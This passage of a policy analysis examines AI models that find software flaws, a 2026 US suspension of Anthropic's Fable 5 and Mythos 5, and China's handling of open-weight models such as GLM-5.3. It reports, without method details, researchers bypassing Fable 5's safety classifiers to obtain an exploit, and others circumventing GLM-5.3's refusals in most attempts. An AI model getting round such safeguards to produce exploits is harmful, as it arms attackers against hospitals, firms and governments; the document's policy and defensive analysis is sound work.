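The state must also decide whether to release the model's weights and, separately, what to do with each flaw the model finds. Knowing that a model is closed is not enough to tell whether its holder is reporting the flaws, as Anthropic has tried to do, or saving them for attacks.

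The number of flaws is another difficulty. The American process assumes that officials from several agencies can discuss each case, but Mythos Preview found 231 serious bugs in one Microsoft product in a month. Officials could set rules for whole classes of flaws, such as reporting everything in hospital equipment, and discuss only the exceptions. A yearly review would also be too slow when rivals can catch up within months. In July 2026 the US government announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate work on software flaws. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts found its promises overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Schlangen (2026), in *When AI Finds a Software Flaw, Who Decides When the Affected Vendor Is Told?*, asks when the software's maker would hear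 of a flaw.

Judging that "nobody but us" can find a flaw becomes a judgement about whether rivals have a comparable model. If only one state has such a model, it may find many flaws that nobody else can. When a rival builds a comparable one, that protection weakens for the whole stock of flaws at about the same time. An agency that had judged 500 flaws separately might think it had spread its risk, although all 500 judgements rested on the same assumption about its rivals.

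Private companies also built the best models, so a government may not be the first to know what those models find. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. The statement did not name any company (Robinson, 2026, *NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say AI firms disclosed discoveries*). Such a warning lets organisations start replacing old cryptography without revealing to attackers exactly where to look.

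China's 2021 rules on software flaws fit AI models poorly. They ban publishing tools made specifically to exploit flaws, but that ban probably does not cover a general-purpose model that can also hack. Yet the rules would make it hard for a Chinese company to run its own version of Project Glasswing with foreign partners. The company could tell a foreign software maker about flaws in its product, but it could not warn the foreign banks and power companies that use the product until the flaws were public.

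### A flaw in software that both sides run

Suppose a state finds a flaw in an email server that both its own ministries and its rival's use. If it reports the flaw, the maker issues a patch and both sides become safer, though anyone slow to install it is in more danger for a while. If it keeps the flaw secret, it can read the rival's email, but the rival may find the same flaw and read the state's email.

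Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year's access to the rival's email would benefit the state by 10 units, and that losing its own email to the rival would harm it by 30. Keeping the flaw secret for the year is worthwhile if 10 is more than 30 times the chance that the rival finds and uses it, so the state should report the flaw if that chance is above one in three.

| Situation | Value of keeping the flaw | Chance the rival finds and uses it | Expected loss | Better choice |
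|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people search for flaws | 10 | 5.7% | 1.7 | Keep |
| The rival has a similar AI model | 10 | 50% | 15 | Report |
| The same, but the state has quietly halved its own exposure | 10 | 50% | 7.5 | Keep |
| The same, and the state's model can cheaply find another way in | 2 | 50% | 7.5 | Report |

The 5.7 per cent is RAND's estimate for one year, used here as a rough stand-in for the chance that a rival finds the flaw. The 50 per cent is a guess at that chance when both sides search the same code with good models.

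In the third row, the state protects its own ministries without telling the maker, for example by blocking the malicious messages before they reach the server. This is hard to do widely because every administrator who installs the protection might leak it, and a rival who obtains the filter can work out the flaw. The state could cover its ministries but hardly the thousands of private companies that use the same server, so those companies would remain vulnerable.

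As the last row shows, a state with a good model can report more flaws without running out than a state with a few hand-made exploits can, as long as it replaces them at least as fast as it reports them.

The conflict largely disappears if the two countries stop using the same software. A state that has moved its ministries to a domestic email server can keep flaws in the foreign one secret without leaving those ministries exposed. Xi's campaign for Chinese operating systems and chips could make it less risky for China to keep flaws in American products secret, even if it is meant only to end China's dependence on those products.

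## How the United States restricted its most capable models

Anthropic imposed the first restriction itself in April 2026, when it judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and offered it only to its Project Glasswing partners. According to Sherwood News' *US Treasury wants to get a look at Anthropic's Mythos model*, European regulators had apparently not been kept informed and wanted to test the model too.

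By the end of June the US government was deciding who could use such models. It first invited developers to cooperate, and ten days later it gave one of them an order.

### The executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the NSA's director consults other officials and decides how good at hacking a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The test is classified. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The partners may get the model long before the public does.

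The order does not require developers to submit a model, wait for a verdict or accept the government's choice of partners, and under one clause the section on frontier models cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers still cannot opt out of NSA oversight, because the agency has to run its benchmark in any case. But if a developer refused to cooperate, the NSA would have to get the model some other way, perhaps by waiting for the public release.

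Much of the rest of the order is about defence. It directs the armed forces to prioritise protecting their own systems, and other agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also created a software-flaw clearinghouse, later called Gold Eagle.

The clause against compulsory licences covers only one section of the order. Another clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers, which include the Commerce Department's power over exports.

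### Three days on sale

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would reach only routine security work, not the model's most dangerous abilities.

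Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past part of this filter. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic, until further notice, to have an "individually-validated license" to export the Mythos or Fable models anywhere, or to provide them to any "foreign person", wherever located.

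The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An internet address or a bank card suggests where a customer is, but the order depended on citizenship and residence status. It covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and one American company's account might serve engineers of ten nationalities. Anthropic therefore cut off every customer that evening. Developers found that automated work had stopped halfway through, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026), and companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones.

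The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that it had made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed exposed a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

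If these results are right, the order withdrew an ability that anyone could get elsewhere, including from a Chinese company outside the Commerce Department's control. But the results come from Anthropic's own tests, and the government has not published its evidence. Officials also had some reason to worry before the testing was finished, because a trick that gets one forbidden answer out of a model may get worse ones. That could justify a short pause for Fable 5, but it does not explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had chosen.

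Fear of foreign spies explains the restrictions better. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that American officials thought some partners that had received Mythos were too closely linked to China. The officials reportedly had a South Korean telecommunications company in mind.

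Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which had been quarrelling with the Pentagon since February. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. The suspicion is reasonable, but Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. Two weeks later, OpenAI also limited the release of a new model at the government's request.

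### Whether a prompt is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

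The letter could apply to people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company in California shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer there, the law treats this as an export to India, unless the engineer is also an American citizen or a lawful permanent resident.

When a foreigner uses a model on a company's servers, it is harder to say what the company exports. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three possibilities: the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model.

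The law fits the weights best because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would affect only the developer's foreign employees. It might also shut out the researchers needed to fix the problem.

One could also argue that the rules control a model's answers, because they cover information "necessary" to develop or use other controlled items, and a working exploit might qualify. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, and this argument would cover only certain answers, since most of what people ask Fable has nothing to do with hacking.

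The third, access, is the broadest and legally the most doubtful. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department itself advised that using cloud software remotely is not an export, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

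The best argument for treating access as an export is that a foreign laboratory could copy some of a model's capability through distillation, without seeing the weights. In distillation, a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing this to ordinary software. An expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. The comparison is sound as a reading of the current rules, but it may become less convincing because it depends on reconstruction being slow and difficult, and the best models are now very good at reverse engineering.

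Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence users in a set of countries that includes China and Russia, so it does not obviously justify requiring a licence to serve a hospital in Denmark. On 18 June members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the public notice process that the first ground requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week after that without settling whether access to a model counts as an export.

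### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, although it was the more dangerous version. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees could use it without a licence. Semafor reported that the list included more than 100 American institutions, among them major companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". This order makes sense if officials cared more about knowing who the users were than about what the model could do.

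On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It complied but objected, writing that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default".

The controls on both of Anthropic's models ended on 30 June. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Lutnick lifted them after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. Anthropic also publicly committed to give government partners earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, warn officials quickly about serious bypasses, share its reports on attackers before publication, and provide staff and computing power for government research.

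Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests from ordinary programmers.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, with safeguards | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
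| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 listed American institutions |
| 30 June to 1 July | The public worldwide, with safeguards | The listed institutions, with talks continuing on other partners |

The episode lasted 18 days. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government lacked proportionate remedies for a security problem. The new classifier is evidence for this, because if it was enough to bring Fable back, the government could have asked for one with a deadline or restricted only the functions in dispute. Sacks says officials did first ask for a fix and Anthropic refused, which would make the order easier to defend. Anthropic's account contradicts his, and the letters that settled the dispute do not establish which account is correct.

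The settlement also gave other developers little guidance. Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) notes that it produced no published standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government. The paper warns that companies may become less open about weaknesses if openness leads to a recall. Amazon's researchers had studied a partner's product, and their report contributed to a worldwide shutdown, so the next team to find a bypass may hesitate to report it.

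Anthropic has started to draft a standard for scoring bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate each bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would score very low for added capability. A shared scale would have given the two sides specific criteria to argue about in June, although the companies drafting it have an interest in a high threshold for intervention.

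### A voluntary framework that few people have read

In early August, the administration finished the framework promised in the executive order but did not publish it. Officials discussed it with invited companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the government would keep models in high-security environments during the 30-day review, limit employees' access to them and record who used them. Several parts of the administration would take part in the review, so no single office would control it.

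The framework's text was still secret on 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. This overstates the framework's legal force, because the executive order gives officials no power to punish a developer who stays out. But the critics have a good case in practice, because any developer who refuses now knows that the Commerce Department can take its best product off the market by sending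 a letter, and that a court might need months to decide whether the letter was lawful. OpenAI accepted a restricted release in June even though it disliked the arrangement and the framework did not yet exist.

### The NSA and the armed forces

Official documents show that the NSA is responsible for judging models' hacking capability, but not that it uses the models to hack anyone. The executive order makes the agency's director responsible for the classified benchmark, and Anthropic says it worked with "relevant national security agencies" while the government was developing its approach.

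The armed forces had a worse relationship with the company. In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. Hegseth publicly welcomed the June order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) noted the strange result that one department had judged Anthropic too dangerous for the government to use, while another had judged its models too dangerous for foreigners.

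In late June, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve Fable 5's return. This suggests that the military had a say in the release of a commercial product, but not that it was using the product. Government agencies were among the institutions that regained access to Mythos 5, but Semafor did not identify them. An agency could use the model to check its own networks, attack someone else's, or both, and would be unlikely to announce an attack.

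The 30-day review could matter more than any of these reports. During the review, the government may have a model that no other outsider can use. At the prices Anthropic paid in the spring, it could run a great many searches for flaws in that month. The executive order leaves open whether the NSA must report the flaws it finds while testing. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process would normally apply, but its charter allows exemptions for flaws covered by a confidentiality agreement, and the order provides for nondisclosure terms between the government and developers. Those terms may only protect the developers' trade secrets, or they might also let the NSA withhold some flaws without the usual review. Outsiders cannot check this while the framework is secret.

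### Licensed sale or state secret

Access now depends on who the user is. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, again as two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI has a similar scheme, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described in June as giving unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

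This arrangement is much closer to the licensed sale of a dangerous product than to a hidden weapon. The developers advertise their models, publish test results and charge for use. They keep the weights, and the government has not taken over the models. A foreign government can study much of Fable's behaviour by opening an account, and read about what Mythos does in Anthropic's reports.

The secrecy is mostly about the rules. The NSA's benchmark is classified, the framework is unpublished and the June letters were private until journalists obtained them. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a published test would show rivals which abilities worry the NSA most and might help developers train models to stay just below the threshold. The reason for not telling a foreign hospital whether it can apply for access is less clear.

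### What it cost the allies

Foreign and American customers lost both models without notice on 12 June. Organisations on the American list began to regain access to Mythos 5 two weeks later, but on 30 June Anthropic was still arranging with the government to restore access for its international partners. Many of those partners run the same software as the Americans, with the same flaws.

The 18-day gap probably did only modest direct damage. Fixes are slow anyway, so pausing the search for flaws would not have delayed most repairs by much. A team that lost the model while responding to an attack would have suffered far more. The lasting harm is that foreign defenders can no longer count on having the model next month.

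In August, Woodward and Rogoyski argued, with Britain in mind, that a country that relies on another country's AI for essential work can lose access to it through a decision it has no part in. European officials had already complained to Washington about this. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) adds that the order undermined America's plan to get the rest of the world to adopt its AI, and strengthened foreign governments' desire for "AI sovereignty", meaning AI under their own control.

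In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026) rejects the idea that Washington deliberately turned a "kill switch" on Europe, and thinks the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern. He is probably right about the intention, since the order also cut off American customers. Unrestricted access had risks for the allies too. Criminals could have used a bypass of Fable's safeguards to attack hospitals in Lyon as well as in Ohio, and if a partner had passed Mythos to Chinese intelligence, European ministries would have been among the likely targets.

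But this reply justifies only having restrictions, not imposing them overnight on every foreign person, including defenders in allied countries whom Anthropic had already vetted. Dependence is also dangerous even when the supplier means well, because a clumsy order cuts off a hospital's defenders as completely as a hostile one.

An ally has several imperfect ways to reduce the risk. It could negotiate guaranteed access, but in August it was still unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Training its own frontier model would give it full control, but few countries can afford it, and the result might well be worse than the American model it replaced. The cheapest protection is to keep an open-weight model such as China's GLM-5.2 running on domestic computers as a reserve. It would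 be weaker than Mythos, but the US government could not cut off access to it. To get the next version, though, the ally would depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights and on the Chinese government continuing to let them.

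## China's choice between open weights and state control

In one of ChinaTalk's three scenarios, Chinese leaders see a model equal to Mythos as a potential "assassin's mace", and the security services do not let anyone publish it. ChinaTalk's article came out in July 2026, and within a month a Chinese model came close to Mythos's level, providing a first test of the scenario.

### Three invented futures

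The three stories, fiction by outside analysts, follow GLM 6, an imaginary model from Z.ai, a real Beijing company also known as Zhipu.

In the open-release story, Z.ai publishes the weights a few hours after announcing the model, before anyone in government has checked how well it can hack. Security researchers soon discover that it finds zero-days, and foreign companies switch to it because it is good and cheap. The Communist Party decides it can tolerate the resulting attacks on Chinese companies. Officials then start checking later models for hacking ability before licensing them.

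Staged access begins when a senior leader hints that ministries and large companies should get breakthrough models first. Z.ai postpones its launch, tests GLM 6 more thoroughly and submits a plan to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Ministries check their own networks while the Ministry of State Security looks for flaws to exploit abroad. Two months later, provincial governments and companies such as Huawei get access. Most Chinese firms wait several more months, and by then other developers have similar models. The public eventually gets a weakened version, and Z.ai sells access to its best models without publishing the weights.

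In the secret-model story, new rules require companies to report every major update and give the government exclusive access for as long as it wants. After the Ministry of State Security and the PLA's cyber force have tested GLM 6, government bodies, including the armed forces, install the full model on their own computers. Z.ai gets a lucrative contract and releases a weakened version, and the CAC stops other companies from publishing their weights. Chinese hackers then break into Paraguay's citizen records and frighten its government into dropping its recognition of Taiwan.

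The four writers disagreed about which story was most likely:

| Writer | Open release | Staged access | Secret state model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

These are the guesses of four colleagues who had been arguing with one another, so the average deserves little weight, but their reasons are more useful. Schneider doubted that Xi would give up a powerful cyberweapon for good publicity, but thought Xi had learned from his crackdown on technology companies that the state could not produce such breakthroughs itself. Zakaria was impressed that Chinese developers had recently launched strong models without visible scrutiny. Ottinger thought that officials wanted Chinese programmers to have the best tools. Zhang pointed to China's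 long history of secret strategic projects and its regulators' preference for preventing trouble early.

The Chinese government could let Z.ai publish its model and still keep a better one for itself. Each writer, however, treats the scenarios as mutually exclusive by giving them probabilities that add up to 100 per cent.

### Openness in public, restrictions in private

In his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Many commentators took this as a promise that Chinese companies would keep publishing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that openness was only the first of Xi's four points, and that the second was to "ensure security and controllability".

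The phrase "open source and openness" also covers much more than model weights. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* traces it to a 2017 Chinese plan, and state media have used it for data sets, cloud computing and chip designs. The chair's statement from a meeting at the Shanghai conference added that governments should "respect enterprise's independent choices" on matters like intellectual property. China could therefore stop publishing its best models without breaking any promise in the speech.

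Reuters reported on 7 July that regulators were considering restrictions on overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. The commerce ministry led the talks and the state planning agency took part, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from registering basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The talks continued after Xi's speech. Four days later, the Financial Times reported that officials were consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, as Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) notes.

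The next release, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, went ahead anyway. Moonshot had promised the weights for 27 July, and they were public by the time Webster wrote in mid-August. He infers that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. But K3's release is weak evidence of how they would treat a Mythos-level model, because an evaluation by the American and British governments found K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. CAISI, the American government centre that took part, called the results preliminary.

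Chinese officials were more worried about Mythos. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, citing Bloomberg, reports that they privately feared the United States would use it as an offensive weapon, and resented that Anthropic denied China access even for ordinary purposes. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, expressed a similar fear in the CAC's journal. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not accuse anyone of using them against China.

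Chen criticised "closed-source ecosystems", described AI as an "international public good", and did not propose that China close its own models. This is weak evidence of what he wants in private, because he runs the ministry that would gain most from a secret model and he did not mention China's own hacking. Still, China would find it awkward to complain about a closed American model while hiding an equivalent. The CAC published a new version of its AI governance framework the day after Chen's article. The new version is non-binding guidance and concentrates on loss of control over AI agents and robots.

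### Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and withheld the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company planned to wait two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, and only selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds.

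The company's explanation was that the model's hacking skills had developed faster than expected. That is a little odd, since Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks. Presumably the size of the improvement surprised the company.

KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives Z.ai's own test results. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly more than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4 per cent, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2, but trailed both American models. On another exploit-building test, with a two-hour limit, it solved 105 tasks, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2.

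Outsiders later confirmed much of this. Abdullahi's *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits in Anthropic's tests. It was weaker at complete operations. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in September, though on a different set of attacks. GLM-5.3 was therefore near the level ChinaTalk had in mind, which American companies had already passed.

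Z.ai published the weights more or less on time. noze's *GLM-5.3* dates their release to 25 August and KIberblick to 28 August.

The two weeks looked like a small, private version of staged access. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists outside testers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and from security firms including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Working with Z.ai, they found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them in Windows, Android and macOS. The cooperation is a little surprising, because Ottinger had predicted that Chinese developers would hate to share a model with their rivals, and Tencent develops its own models. It may have been easier because the partners used the model in controlled environments and did not receive a copy.

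The list does not include a ministry, but the state could have benefited indirectly, since 151 companies have to report flaws to the Ministry of State Security's database. If some of the testers are among those companies, the ministry may have learned of some of the 2,436 flaws before the foreign software makers could fix them. The delay would have given the state some of the benefit it gets in ChinaTalk's staged-access scenario, without any official programme.

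The delay did little to prevent misuse. Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the refusal training comes with the downloaded weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that closed models are safer, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the test, so an exaggerated figure would be easy to expose. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were out.

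The delay also gave Chinese officials two weeks' notice. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast discussion from July, Zakaria argued that regulators might miss a dangerous model because they did not test for hacking ability. They did not need to test GLM-5.3, because its developer had publicly said it was unusually good at hacking. The release still went ahead, so officials either approved it or chose not to step in.

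Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the best evidence so far against the idea that Beijing would hoard such a model. China had something to lose from the release, even though the Americans already had better models. In ChinaTalk's secret-model scenario, China benefits from a model weaker than the best American ones by attacking countries that have nothing comparable. Publishing GLM-5.3 gave those countries' defenders the same tool, along with any criminals who wanted to attack China.

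### The October export rules

Seven weeks after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, China's government proposed the first rules that might stop a similar release. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's list of controlled technologies. The draft adds 14 technologies that nobody may export and 26 that companies may export only under restrictions. Of these 40 technologies, 23 concern AI.

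Two of the additions directly concern hacking. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would also prohibit the export of AI agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, and of the core technology of large models trained on the country's key sensitive data.

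The draft has large exceptions. Foreigners could still use a controlled model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that new open-source exports would get a simplified licence, and that technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. The exemption for public technology means the draft would not apply to GLM-5.3.

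A future model is different because it is not public until its developer publishes it, and officials could refuse even a simplified licence. The draft is also unclear about general-purpose models. If "technology for generating malicious code" means tools built for that purpose, the rule would hardly affect Z.ai or Moonshot. If it covers any model that can write a working exploit, it would forbid the publication of nearly every strong programming model and make the promise of simplified licensing almost meaningless. The ministries probably intend something closer to the narrower reading, since the commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable.

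The first decisions under the new procedure favoured openness. On 22 October the final list was still pending, but companies already had to register certain exports in advance. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that an account affiliated with state television announced that day that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. Both companies make widely used models, but neither was known for a hacking capability like GLM-5.3's, so officials have not yet had to decide publicly whether to allow the release of a model with that capability.

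The draft is almost the opposite of the American order of June, which stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's models. China would let foreigners use a model but might stop them from taking a copy, which makes sense for a country that wants to sell AI abroad without giving the technology away. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) quotes Chinese officials describing the revision as part of routine trade management and not directed at any specific country. The other additions, in biomedicine and solar panels, have nothing to do with hacking.

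### A model with the attacks left out

Moonshot AI tried another approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it presented on 23 October. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data but still published the weights. The Next Web, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), reports that removing the material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) dates the release of the weights to 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft export rules.

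In principle, filtering the training data suits open weights better than refusal training does. A model trained to refuse still contains the knowledge, so a user only has to get around the refusals. If the training data was filtered, the user has to supply the missing material, either by retraining the model on it or by giving the model a way to search for it. Both take more skill than writing a clever prompt, though probably not more than a state or a competent criminal group has.

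The filter had a modest measured effect. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 per cent on the same test. K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent and would have scored 90.5 per cent without the filter, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. It also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent of the tasks, but an attacker who can try again many times would hardly notice the difference.

The result fits Carlini and colleagues' conclusion that Mythos Preview's skill at exploits came from general progress in programming and reasoning. A developer can filter texts about attacks out of the training data, but removing programming as well would ruin the product. Filtering may do more to limit skills that depend on rare knowledge, such as the details of a particular industrial controller, but one overall score can't show that. It also makes the model less useful to defenders, who need to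 know how attacks work.

Moonshot's figures also suggest that it had at least a trial version without the filter. A government that wanted both a popular open model and a private weapon could ask a developer to release the filtered version and hand over the unfiltered one. Nobody has shown that Chinese officials asked for the unfiltered version or received it. But it would be hard to tell from a public model's reduced hacking skill whether the developer was being careful or the state was keeping a better version.

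### Who could stop a release

Webster has no doubt that the government can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, "whether through legal or other means". The published rules don't make clear who would do it.

| Body | Its hold over a release | What it probably wants |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Reviews and registers public AI services before launch | Control of political content, and no disaster that it could have prevented |
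| Commerce ministry, with the science ministry | Decides which technologies may leave the country | Sales abroad without losing core technology |
| Ministry of State Security | Warnings to the leadership and pressure on companies | Flaws to exploit, and safer Chinese networks |
| Industry ministry | Influence over technology companies | Better tools for Chinese firms |
| Foreign ministry | A voice in the debate | Goodwill, especially in poorer countries |
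| Party leadership | Can overrule all of them | Both development and security |

The last column is partly guesswork, and the aims it lists for the industry and foreign ministries come from ChinaTalk's scenarios. The CAC is the body that developers deal with most, but its reviews apply to public services, and a file that people download and run themselves is not obviously a service. Zhang thinks the formal rules matter less than regular contact, because the CAC talks to the leading developers and would hear about an exceptional model before its release. A phone call would probably be enough to stop the release, because Chinese companies remember what regulators did to the ride-hailing company DiDi and the payments company Ant Group.

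Ottinger is less confident that a warning would reach officials in time. Researchers she met in China intended to make their models exactly as safe as the law required and then get on with their work. Z.ai did more than the law required in August, although a two-week delay is an easy precaution to take.

Just before GLM-5.3's weights came out, Webster offered several reasons why Chinese officials had tolerated earlier open releases, which may also explain why they didn't stop this one, if they could have. He doubts that they fear dissidents with open models as much as ChinaTalk's secret-model story assumes, since anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience faces identity checks and surveillance. China was also already vulnerable to foreign hackers, so a new model does more to change the kind of danger than to create it. An attacker needs expertise and computing power as well as a model,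 and it is hard to name a group that has both, wants to attack China and was only waiting for a better open model.

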